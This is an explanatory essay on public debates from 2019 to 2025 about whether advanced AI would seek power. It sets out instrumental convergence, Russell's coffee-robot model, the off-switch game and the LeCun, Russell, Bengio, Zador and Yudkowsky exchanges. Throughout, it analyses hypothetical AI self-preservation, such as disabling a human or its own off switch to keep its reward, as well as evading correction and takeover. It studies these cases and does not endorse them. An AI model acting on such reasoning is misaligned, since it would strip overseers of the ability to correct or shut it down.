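# Public debates on AI existential risk, 2023 to 2025, and what each side said about power-seeking

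## The different claims about AI and power-seeking

Between 2023 and 2025, leading AI researchers, as well as writers and commentators, argued in public debates, on recorded programmes and on social media about whether advanced AI threatens human survival. They called this danger existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped found the modern study of neural networks, took the risk seriously. So did Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who had warned of it for about two decades. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thought the fear was mistaken and became its most prominent critic.

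Much of the debate is about the idea that AI systems would seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Seeking power here means acting to gain or keep the ability to bring about outcomes, for instance by acquiring resources or preventing one's own shutdown. This idea covers at least six separate claims, though people on both sides often treated it as one. An argument that refutes one of the claims may not refute the others.

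### Final and instrumental goals

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a wide range of agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps it reach another goal. For example, a woman who wants to visit her sister abroad and a neighbour who wants to learn the cello have different final goals, but both need money. Someone who knew neither of their plans could still guess that both would want it.

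The instrumental convergence thesis goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro described tendencies that advanced systems of any design would have "unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He lists self-preservation, the preservation of one's goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these because they would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

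Philosophers have since argued mostly about whether having goals of almost any kind implies seeking power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in this thesis and thinks it most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is more sceptical. He finds that rationality alone gives an agent with random desires some biases, such as towards keeping later choices open, but none towards acquiring resources. He concludes that this is at best weak support for fears of catastrophe.

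### Six claims

The *drive claim* is that intelligence by itself brings a desire to dominate, so that no mind could become very capable without acquiring one. A single highly capable system without that desire would refute it. Bostrom rejects the drive claim. His "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on a beach. He also regretted Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. He remarks that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, though people with all sorts of aims do it to stay out of trouble. Neither the drive claim nor the usefulness claim entails the other, since a mind could crave domination that helped it with nothing else, and domination could be useful to a mind that had no craving for it.

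The *usefulness claim* is that survival, resources and control would help with most goals. It is about what would further goals, so it could be true in a world without AI. Exceptions are easy to invent, such as Gallow's example of an agent whose only goal is its own destruction. But because the claim covers only most goals, a critic would have to show that exceptions are about as common as the goals that fit it. And if "power" means the ability to get whatever one wants without giving anything up, the claim becomes true by definition and, as Gallow observes, uninteresting, because anything is harmless to have if one gives up nothing for it.

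Power can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow says that a billion dollars might help him achieve his aims, but that he is not at all likely to try for it, given the time it would take and the odds of failure. So the claim that power is useful does not entail anything about what an agent will do, even one that reasons perfectly.

The *optimality claim*, which gets around this by stipulation, is that a perfect maximiser of a fixed goal will take power when it can and when doing so has no drawbacks. A maximiser is an agent that ranks outcomes and always picks the act with the best expected result by its own ranking. Setting drawbacks aside makes it possible to prove theorems. Suppose a machine must end up permanently either "off" or in one of two states it can reach only by staying on. It could rank these three outcomes in six orders. "Off" comes first in two of them, so in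 the other four the machine does better to stay on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2021. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) explains that, for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many ways of shuffling those rewards among the states favour the wider set of options as favour the narrower one. Tarsney proves a stronger result for a stricter notion of power. If an option widens in every direction the range of probabilities that an agent can give to outcomes, an agent with randomly drawn preferences will choose it with probability one.

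A maximiser cannot, by definition, turn down power that would help it and has no drawbacks, so critics of the optimality claim challenge those conditions rather than look for a counterexample. Gaining power usually has drawbacks. In an example of Gallow's, a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery if it stopped to hoard resources. But a modest goal does not always prevent power-seeking. Bostrom imagines a machine that has made the 32 paperclips it set out to make but keeps acquiring resources to recount them, because no other action would serve its goal better.

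None of this yet predicts how real machines will behave, since they may not maximise anything. Thorstad adds that a given system acts on the rewards it has, regardless of what it would do if they were shuffled. He imagines replacing the single "off" state in the three-state example with ten harmless idle states, which the machine can move among but never leave. An idle state then comes first in ten out of every twelve preference orderings, so the same counting favours a machine that retires voluntarily. Either the danger is very easy to remove, or counting preferences is a poor guide to what a machine will do. The second seems more likely, and it weakens predictions based on the theorem, though the theorem itself still holds.

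The *prediction claim* is that AI systems, as people will actually build and train them, will seek power unless someone prevents it. For this to be true, training would have to leave systems with goals that reach beyond the task at hand and too little concern for the reasons against taking power. Training has already gone wrong in small ways. Thorstad recounts how an agent rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes in view learned to put a bucket over its head, and how another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys. He thinks such simple systems are far from what a catastrophe would require. He also asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it declined with sensible reasons. Its answer is decent evidence that the model can state the moral objection, but weaker evidence about how a system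 would behave if it worked for days on its own with real resources.

To refute the prediction claim, someone would need to show that capable systems, trained in ordinary ways and without special safeguards, regularly pass up real opportunities to gain power. This is hard to show because the claim includes the condition "unless someone prevents it", and developers put some safeguards into nearly everything they release. A system may behave well because of those safeguards.

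Even if the prediction claim is true, it doesn't establish how much power AI systems would seek or whether they would get it. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, and that very few people who like money want to rule the world. A system that lied to avoid deletion, or secretly used more computing time than its users had allowed, would confirm the prediction claim without threatening anyone's survival.

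According to the *takeover claim*, AI systems seeking power would succeed and leave humanity without control. To do this, they would have to overcome people and the tools and institutions people use to defend themselves. Their gain in power would also have to come at humanity's expense, which is not guaranteed. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. Parties compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. Good reasons to think that defences will keep pace with AI capabilities would be strong evidence against the takeover claim, much stronger than a few failed attempts by weak systems.

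The last claim on the list, the *possibility claim*, is that the probability of such a catastrophe is too high to neglect. The takeover claim does not entail it, because the takeover claim only concerns what would happen if a power-seeking system appeared, and the chance of that could be close to nil. One can hold the possibility claim while thinking that the prediction claim and the takeover claim are each more likely false than true. Someone who gives the prediction claim one chance in three, and gives takeover one chance in five if the prediction is true, arrives at a probability of about 7%. Few people would board an aeroplane with a 7% chance of crashing. Tarsney similarly says that an even chance that the first superintelligent agent shows power-seeking tendencies would be "more than enough to worry about".

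To refute the possibility claim, a sceptic has to show that the probability is low enough to ignore. Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, which Thorstad treats as a leading one, has six premises: that powerful agentic systems become feasible; that there are strong incentives to build them; that alignment, which means making a system pursue what its makers or users intend, is much harder than producing something that looks fit to deploy; that some misaligned systems seek power over people; that this grows into the disempowerment of humanity; and that such an outcome is an existential catastrophe. Doubting any one premise lowers the overall probability, but it becomes negligible only if the sceptic is nearly certain that one is false or substantially doubts several. How low a probability must be to count as negligible is partly a question of values.

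### Four common denials

Sceptics in the public debates repeatedly gave the same four replies. One is that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. This reply denies only the claim that AI would have a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues for concern without relying on that claim. In his example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it has no wish to dominate anyone, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead.

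Another reply is that designers will add safeguards. This addresses the prediction claim, but that claim already makes an exception for prevention. Omohundro wrote that intelligent systems would need careful design to keep them from harmful behaviour, so an engineer who promises careful design does not contradict him. They would disagree if the engineer thought that the design was easy, or that companies would do it properly without being forced to. Their dispute would then be about how hard alignment is and how companies behave, which facts about instrumental goals will not settle.

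Sceptics also reply to the prediction claim that present systems want nothing, though the claim is about future systems. The reply has some force. Gallow asks why a machine could not play chess and direct air traffic without desiring anything, as other technology works without desires, although he then grants the desires for the sake of argument. Tarsney, writing in 2025, thought language models were not very goal-directed on their own, but noted that developers can build them into larger systems that make plans and carry them out, and have a financial incentive to do so. It hardly matters for the prediction claim whether such a system wants things as people do, provided that it reliably chooses whatever leads to some result.

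The remaining reply, that other AI systems or people would stop a rogue AI, is an objection to the takeover claim. Bostrom conceded in 2012 that rivals of similar strength might qualify his thesis in ways nobody yet understood. The reply is also an objection to the prediction claim. A system that expects to lose has less reason to try to take over, so Tarsney expects the thesis to predict little in a world of many competing powers. The reply assumes that the other AI systems would be on humanity's side.

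### Strawmen, and people who talk past each other

The debate includes so many claims that it is easy to refute the wrong one. A strawman is a weaker or different claim that a speaker attributes to an opponent and refutes in place of the one the opponent holds. Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, identified a second form of the fallacy. As *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) summarizes it, the speaker picks a relatively weak opponent and so misrepresents the state of the debate. Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, call this a weak man. Somebody on the other side does hold the claim, but the speaker treats it as that side's best case. For example, a speaker refutes a weak man by accurately quoting a blogger who believes that clever machines will lust for power, then declaring the matter closed.

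Attacking a poor argument is not in itself unfair. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) defends the practice where it clears bad arguments out of the way, but objects to using it to shut down discussion too early and to make the opponent look unworthy of a reply. A speaker in a public debate therefore commits a strawman when the opponent present did not hold the claim under attack and the speaker offered its refutation as settling the matter. If the opponent did hold the claim, the attack is fair even when it fails. If the speaker goes on to address the opponent's real position, the earlier attack has done little harm. The second condition matters especially on a stage, because the audience may not know what the opponent believes. As *Fooling the Victim* (2021) points out, the person whose view a strawman distorts is typically not the person it fools.

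The motte-and-bailey is a fault in argument in which a speaker asserts a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and later returns to the bold one. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named it after a type of medieval castle whose occupants lived in an open yard, the bailey, and fled to a fortified mound, the motte, when attacked. He coined the term for a critique of postmodernism, as Practical Ethics' *Motte and Bailey Doctrines* (2014) recounts, and Slate Star Codex's post *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) helped popularise it. Gallow finds a motte-and-bailey in the common remark that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain resources, which can mean that resources would be useful to the AI or that it would be rational for the AI to pursue them. People agree to the remark in the first sense, which is easier to accept, but the argument depends on the second. In a debate,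 a speaker may retreat further, from "it will kill us all" to "you cannot rule it out". Sceptics can also retreat, from "there is no danger" to "there is no danger from today's systems".

Two people can also misunderstand each other when neither has misrepresented anything. For example, one speaker might put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and want precautions, while the other replies that catastrophe is unlikely, which is true even by the first speaker's estimate. The first is defending the possibility claim, and the second is denying that the prediction and takeover claims are both true. Their crux, the point on which changing their minds would change their conclusions, may be whether a one-in-ten chance is tolerable, and they can talk for an hour without discussing it.

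## The 2019 Facebook exchange between LeCun, Russell, Bengio and Zador

Most of these claims and denials had already appeared in a Facebook comment thread in the autumn of 2019, whose participants included LeCun, Russell, Bengio and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. Ben Pace copied the comments into *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, tidying the formatting and fixing some typos.

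### "Don't Fear the Terminator"

LeCun and Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American on 26 September 2019. They argue, mainly from evolution, that a sentient AI would not want to take over the world. Intelligence, they write, no more creates a drive for domination than horns do. People tend to link the two because intelligence helped our primate ancestors win social dominance. LeCun and Zador describe intelligence as an ability to pursue goals, which does not supply the goals themselves. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, they argue, but AI systems never went through it, so they had no need to develop one and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

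LeCun and Zador cite other intelligent animals to argue that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance, though males occasionally fight over females.

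This is a good argument against the claim that AI would have a drive to dominate, but it is much weaker against the claim that power would be useful to it. A female orangutan may leave her neighbours alone because she would gain very little by dominating them, and the males fight when there is something to win. Testosterone and the prospect of gain therefore explain the animals' behaviour about equally well. The fact that evolution gave animals a survival instinct also doesn't show that nothing else could make a machine protect itself.

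### The coffee robot

When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, a commenter named Elliot Olds pointed out that it left out the argument of people who worry about AI, who think that power and survival would help with almost any ultimate goal. He gave the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, which would resist shutdown because shutdown would stop it making money. Olds said he had never seen LeCun address this argument.

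Russell then expressed the point as a small Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions that move it from one state to another and collects rewards. In his example, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, even though nobody has given it hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct. Russell added that nobody could address the point because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

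Bengio asked LeCun for his response, and LeCun gave five:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to protect itself, and its owner can turn it off.
2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms.
3. Only someone rather incompetent would leave out a way of adding new terms later, to stop bad behaviour that nobody had foreseen.
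4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and its size and needs leave it open to physical attack. A virus can kill a person without being clever.
5. A second machine, built solely to neutralise the first, would win every time with similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

LeCun said he understood instrumental convergence perfectly well but thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

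The replies about safeguards contradict the prediction claim, while those about physical attack and a second machine are mainly objections to the takeover claim. LeCun offered no evidence that specialised machines always win. He later compared such machines to a police force with authority only over AI systems. The comparison describes what their designers would intend, but not how they would achieve it.

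Zador questioned whether switching off the human would be the robot's best strategy. He argued that attacking people would be risky unless the robot were omnipotent, because they might retaliate or build "protector robots" to stop it. An omnipotent robot could keep itself running in endless other ways, for instance by putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. He concluded that killing all humans would almost never be the best strategy.

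Russell sarcastically asked whether 2+2 was not equal to 4 because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. He had only said what was optimal in the model as he had defined it. Zador compared killing people for coffee to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is a solution but not a natural or likely one. His comparison fits the real world reasonably well, since a robot there could deliver the coffee in many ways, but it fits Russell's model poorly because the robot's only choice is whether to press the button.

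### The example in numbers

Some invented numbers make it easier to see what each of them was right about; none of the participants used these. Let R be the value of the coffee to the robot. If the robot leaves the human alone, there is a chance p that she switches it off before the coffee arrives, so it can expect a reward of (1 − p)R. If it disables her, there is a chance q that this backfires and it delivers no coffee, perhaps because other people step in. Its designers may also have written a penalty c for disabling people into its objective. Its expected reward is then (1 − q)R − c. The robot disables the human only if the second figure is larger than the first, which simplifies to

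(p − q)R > c.

| | R | p | q | c | (p − q)R | Does the robot disable the human? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's robot | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Disabling her is risky | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.04 | No |
| The designers add a penalty | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | No |
| Same penalty, more valuable coffee | 10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.1 | Yes |

Russell was right about the optimality claim. When disabling the human carries no risk and no penalty, the robot does it for any p above zero, even one in a million. Zador's objection amounts to raising q, and LeCun's safeguard terms amount to raising c. They were right that either change is enough to reverse the result. But this doesn't show a mistake in Russell's reasoning, because the optimality claim only covers cases where taking power has no drawbacks. LeCun and Zador were disputing the prediction claim, that the robots people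 build will resemble the one in the first row. Repeating that Russell's mathematics was correct did not help, because the mathematics could not settle that dispute.

The last row shows why a fixed penalty may still fail. A penalty of 0.02 protects the human when the coffee is worth 1 but not when it is worth 10. The robot also disables the human if R stays at 1 and c at 0.02, but p rises to 0.05 because people grow nervous about the robot. And q presumably falls as robots become more capable. So a penalty that looked generous in testing could be too small for a very capable robot with an important job, just when people most want to stop it.

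LeCun could reasonably answer that the designers could set c at least as high as R. Since p − q can never exceed 1, the robot would then never disable anyone. This works if the designers know the largest reward the robot will ever face and if the penalty covers every way of stopping the human from using the switch. A penalty for harming people would not apply to Zador's forcefield, for example. Russell replied that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid. Richard Mallah, another participant, added that there were too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that companies had strong reasons to sell AI before it was safe enough.

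LeCun's first reply also applies to the coffee robot. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reward left to lose and so no reason to disable anyone. But it decides before the delivery whether to disable someone, and a robot whose job is to keep an office supplied with coffee never finishes that job.

### Uncertainty instead of a penalty

Russell wanted to abandon the fixed objective altogether. He had already worked on an alternative with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The paper reported that earlier researchers had tried to adjust a robot's objective so that it would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before. At best, the robot became indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. This is some evidence that LeCun's "simple terms in the objective" are harder to write than he suggested.

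In the game, the robot is trying to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the robot sees a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If she can tell a good plan from a bad one, waiting is worth 6, because she stops only the bad plan. So the robot leaves its switch alone, because her decision is evidence of the plan's value. In the coffee example, by contrast, the human's chance of switching the robot off has nothing to do with whether the coffee is good for her, so the robot treats her only as an obstacle.

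The remedy depends on the human's reliability and on the robot's uncertainty about the value of its plan. If the human makes the wrong choice more than 40% of the time, the robot in this example does better to act without asking, even though it is uncertain. If it is certain that its plan is worth 10, any chance that she will make a mistake gives it a reason to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that bypassing the human is sometimes correct, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the human reasons imperfectly, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she prefers. Bengio said in the thread that he liked Russell's approach. LeCun instead proposed an objective with a trainable part, so that the people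 in charge of a system could teach it to behave without reprogramming it.

### The dispute over Facebook's clicks

The AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would build machines not aligned with human values. Russell replied that people do it all the time, because standard AI methods assume a fixed and known objective. One of his examples was existing software that selects social media posts to maximise clicks.

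LeCun responded that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier, and had taken measures against clickbait. Russell said this proved his point. He argued that Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that was not very smart but was very powerful, because it reached billions of people for hours every day. LeCun replied that bad side effects had appeared and the company had dealt with them, as happens with any technology. He noted that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts.

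Even LeCun's account of his own employer's conduct counts against his remark that only the unbelievably stupid would leave out the safeguards. Facebook's engineers were not stupid, and they still chose an objective that the company later had to abandon. The episode also supports his claim that people can correct an objective after something goes wrong. It cannot show whether they could correct a system that had a reason to resist and the ability to do so, because the click-maximising software did nothing to stop Facebook from replacing it.

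Near the end of the thread, LeCun listed what he thought everyone might agree on: nobody can foresee all the effects of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be open to change, and people must change them when bad effects appear. He suspected that the disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with an objective nobody could modify. He thought that risk was low. But instrumental convergence is partly an argument about this risk, since an agent that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to keep anyone from changing it. Bengio had said earlier that future systems might foil attempts to set their objectives. LeCun replied that people could build equally powerful AI systems to set those objectives, which he compared to training one neural network to judge the output of another. Bengio objected that such judges tend to be biased and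 that there was much more research to do.

### Bengio's summary

Partway through, Bengio summed up both sides' arguments. In his account, LeCun and Zador said that people would be stupid to build in an instinct for dominance, while Russell said that dangerous behaviour could arise without one, from subgoals and an imperfect objective. LeCun and Zador said that people would add the right laws. Russell doubted that anyone could get the laws completely right, and feared that a powerful AI would exploit any gap. Bengio thought the main question was whether people could handle misalignment. He thought it unclear that they could, but reasonable to expect that they would be able to in future.

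He also suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and Russell would not. This is the possibility claim, and it could explain much of the disagreement, because a 0.1% chance of everyone alive in 2019 dying amounts to nearly eight million expected deaths. Zador said that he agreed with much of the summary and that alignment was not a solved problem, but he thought killer robots were a distraction from more serious issues. LeCun commented on two other parts of the summary, and neither he nor Zador responded to the suggestion about the 99.9% chance.

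LeCun said that until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for autonomous, intelligent machines, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019), published two weeks after the article, opened with that line. The report correctly explained that the dispute was about instrumental convergence. It ended by asking how much effort to spend on a problem that, by many expert estimates, had a chance very close to zero of occurring. Bengio had raised a similar question, but the report left out his answer that such a chance might still be too high.

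### Who attacked a strawman

Russell complained that arguing against built-in emotions was "completely missing the point", which is a fair criticism of the article. LeCun and Zador attributed the fear of a takeover to people who confuse intelligence with a drive for dominance. Many filmgoers may confuse the two, but Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell did not. LeCun knew of their better argument, since Russell had used it against him by name in *Vanity Fair* in 2017. The article is therefore a weak man, because LeCun and Zador answered only the weaker argument and treated the question of takeover as more or less closed. LeCun later answered the better argument in the thread, but people who read only the article would not have learned that it existed.

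Russell's complaint is less fair as a criticism of what LeCun and Zador wrote in the thread. By then they were discussing safeguards and retaliation, and neither reply depends on whether robots have emotions. LeCun then misrepresented Russell in turn by saying that it missed the point to argue that "emotions of survival" would inevitably lead to dangerous behaviour. Russell had said repeatedly that his robot had no such emotions.

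The *Vanity Fair* interview is harder to judge. According to the magazine, LeCun had told the BBC that nobody would build robots with human drives such as hunger or self-preservation. Russell said that LeCun "keeps saying that there's no reason why machines would have any self-preservation instinct", and called this "simply and mathematically false". This exaggerates LeCun's claim, because a machine can have a reason to protect itself even if nobody built in a drive to do so. Russell also overstated his own case by saying that a machine with any goal whatsoever would have a reason to preserve itself, and that it would kill anyone who threatened it on the way to fetch coffee. The first claim has exceptions, as Gallow's example showed, and the second holds only if killing has a small enough downside for the machine. In the Facebook thread, he made claims only about the model he had defined.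 LeCun said that Russell had called him stupid. The passage he pasted in as proof does not contain the word, though Russell's remark that people had explained the matter to LeCun "in very simple terms" is condescending.

LeCun also conceded, though it got little attention, that instrumental subgoals exist, and disputed only their strength. He wrote that they are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", or else solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate. In the coffee example he is right in one sense, because the gain from disabling the human, (p − q)R, can never exceed the value of the coffee. But the robot compares that gain with the penalty, not with the value of the coffee, so even a weak subgoal can determine what it does if nothing stronger opposes it. Orangutans do show that a fairly intelligent animal can live without seeking much power, and it is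 reasonable to ask why engineers trying to build machines like that should fail. But they don't show how likely AI training is to succeed, because evolution is a very different process.

### Turner's verdict

The AI researcher Alexander Turner was already looking for a formal proof of instrumental convergence when the thread appeared. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) wrote *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* partly to clarify this dispute. A later version of the paper contains the 2021 theorem about shuffled rewards. They cite LeCun and Zador among those who think the worry comes from treating machines as human. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do on average across many possible rewards. In their theorem, the tendency to stay on comes from the structure of the environment rather than from anything human in the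 agent. That supports Russell on the optimality claim. They explicitly make no claims about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible, so they don't resolve LeCun and Zador's objections.

Turner later called the exchange very confused and doubted that it had changed anyone's mind much. He often agreed with Russell and Bengio, and thought LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points. He thought the four should have specified an environment and their beliefs about what the AI's objective might be, and then debated how likely it was that seeking power would be optimal, or that a system would learn to do it. In the coffee example, that would have meant asking how often (p − q)R would exceed c for the robots that people are likely to build. The participants instead argued over whether one choice of numbers was silly.

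He now thinks his review was wrong to treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals. Reward during training strengthens whatever processes in the system led to it, and the finished system need not pursue reward at all. A robot trained with rewards for fetching coffee might learn coffee-fetching habits and never calculate whether to disable anyone. This weakens the step from Russell's model to real machines. It also weakens LeCun's remedy, because a penalty added to the training reward would influence what the system learns without guaranteeing that it would treat disabling people as something to avoid. LeCun had himself observed that existing systems learn from an objective in advance and then carry out their task without regard to it. He concluded that they could not spontaneously deviate from what they had learned. But what they learn can itself be wrong, as it was for the key-collecting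 agent.

Russell returned to the danger of fixed objectives on the Munk Debates podcast in February 2021. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), he defended the motion that the quest for "true AI" is one of the great existential risks of our time. The Computing Community Consortium reports that his opponent, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, replied that superintelligence was too far off to be a short-term existential risk and that surveillance, bias and untrustworthy systems deserved attention first.

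## LeCun and Yudkowsky on Twitter, April 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, and he founded LessWrong, a community blog where many people discuss AI safety. He thinks nobody currently has a realistic chance of building an extremely intelligent AI without disaster, and that the world should therefore stop trying.

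Yudkowsky and LeCun argued about AI existential risk on Twitter in April 2023. Shortly before, an open letter signed by Bengio had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* records LeCun opposing the pause in a conversation with Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the Twitter posts in *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* (Mowshowitz 2023) and added a commentary in which he sides firmly with Yudkowsky. He describes LeCun as "doubling down" on the position that it is dangerously irresponsible to call smarter-than-human AI an existential threat. Mowshowitz later added LeCun's exchanges with Elon Musk and the physicist Max Tegmark, and LessWrong readers argued about all of it in the comments.

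### Corporate law

LeCun argued that people already know how to control entities more capable than any one person, because they control corporations through corporate law. Like his 2019 replies about safeguards, this argument addresses the prediction claim. It works only if corporations are a fair model of superintelligent AI and the law controls corporations well enough.

Yudkowsky denied that large groups of people are a fair model of superintelligent AI. "Humans really scale very poorly", he wrote. He granted that all of Meta's employees with spears could overrun one defender with a spear, but he doubted that together they would exceed the mathematician John von Neumann "for brilliance in every dimension". He also noted that the chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat a large crowd of players led by four grandmasters.

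A commenter on Mowshowitz's post objected that most economic work resembles the battle more than the chess game, because more people can do more things at once. That is true of building cars, but controlling a corporation is more like chess, and a thousand players who each see five moves ahead do not together see five thousand. Another commenter thought that the closest thing a corporation does to an AI deceiving people is looking for loopholes in the law, where even in the worst case it can do no better than its best employee. Having more people does help somewhat. If each of 1,000 lawyers has a one-in-1,000 chance of spotting a loophole, the chance that at least one of them spots it is about 63%. But if none of them is able to spot it, hiring more lawyers like them won't help. Regulators can keep up with corporations partly because both employ people of similar ability, but they would have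 no such parity with a much more intelligent machine.

There is also some doubt about how well the law controls corporations. Mowshowitz repeated a point by Daniel Eth that the East India Company acquired armies and took over a large part of the world's population. Commenters added that Shell had hidden what it knew about climate change and, like Russell in 2019, brought up Facebook's own software. LeCun could again reply that people survived all of this and corrected some of it. One commenter therefore imagined a button that was equally likely to multiply a company's revenue by ten or destroy the Earth, and he thought a corporation would press it. That is doubtful, because its directors would die too, but he was right that nobody could fix the result with a new law, as people have done after corporate failures they survived.

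### Would dangerous subgoals arise?

Yudkowsky's case does not need the drive claim. *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, an earlier chatroom conversation between Yudkowsky and the blogger Scott Alexander, covers how hard it is to get the right goals into an AI and when AI systems act as consequentialists, which roughly means choosing actions for their results. A system that acts this way and has the wrong goals may have the same reason as Russell's coffee robot to stop people from interfering, which is the prediction claim. Yudkowsky's remarks about von Neumann and Kasparov support the takeover claim, because they suggest that a machine could outmatch large numbers of people working together.

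LeCun's corporate law comparison addressed the prediction claim poorly. Elsewhere he repeatedly disputed the drive claim. In a post after the exchange, he called it "preposterous" that intelligent systems would "inevitably want to take over, dominate humans, or just destroy humanity through negligence". He wrote that they would have to be "specifically designed to do so", and that people would obviously design them not to. Futurism reports another series of posts in which he repeated his evolutionary argument and added that AI assistants would have hardwired drives of their own. He asked why anyone would feel threatened by leading machines smarter than themselves, when political and business leaders have staff smarter than they are.

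The word "inevitably" overstates the opposing prediction, which allows for prevention, and so makes it easier to reject. LeCun did mention negligence, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky feared than a wish to dominate. But his answer does not work for negligence, because negligent harm is not specifically designed. One commenter took the post to dismiss the possibility that alignment might fail, and guessed that LeCun would back off if pressed. That seems likely, given what he had conceded in 2019 about unforeseen effects.

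The comparison with staff has a similar weakness. A minister can rely on clever advisers partly because they share many of her interests, and she can dismiss them if they don't. Yudkowsky and LeCun disagreed about whether people could rely on a clever machine in the same way.

### Does anyone have a safe design?

LeCun had thought for years that only bad engineering could produce a dangerous AI. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a Facebook post in which he wrote that a takeover would require "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes". He compared it to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody could turn off. He jokingly labelled the post as not really serious, but it fits what he said in 2019 and 2023.

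By 2023 LeCun's confidence also rested on objective-driven AI, his proposed design for systems that plan their actions to satisfy set objectives and safety constraints. In Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous* (June 2023), he agreed that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, were unsafe, but said they were not the future and predicted that developers would almost completely abandon them within a few years. More than three years later developers have not done so, and even a sound argument that his own design is safe would be little evidence that the systems companies now sell are safe.

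In *Munk AI debate*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes writes that LeCun thinks he knows in broad outline how to make a subservient human-level AI, but that the approach would not work. Byrnes thought this was probably the biggest source of his disagreement with LeCun. The dispute is better framed as one about whether LeCun's approach would work than about whether machines would seek power, because two people can agree that a badly designed system would resist shutdown and still disagree about whether a particular design would.

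LeCun made that dispute hard to pursue by also saying that there was nothing yet to discuss. In one of the exchanges that Mowshowitz added, he repeated his line from 2019 that without a "semi credible design" people were "discussing the sex of angels". In another post he said that alignment would be manageable and less difficult than many had claimed, but that it was "mere speculation" until somebody had a design for human-level AI. The second claim undermines the first, because if nobody can know whether an undesigned machine would be dangerous, nobody can know that making it safe will be manageable. LeCun could reasonably say that he has a promising sketch and expects it to work, but that does not justify calling the opposite expectation preposterous.

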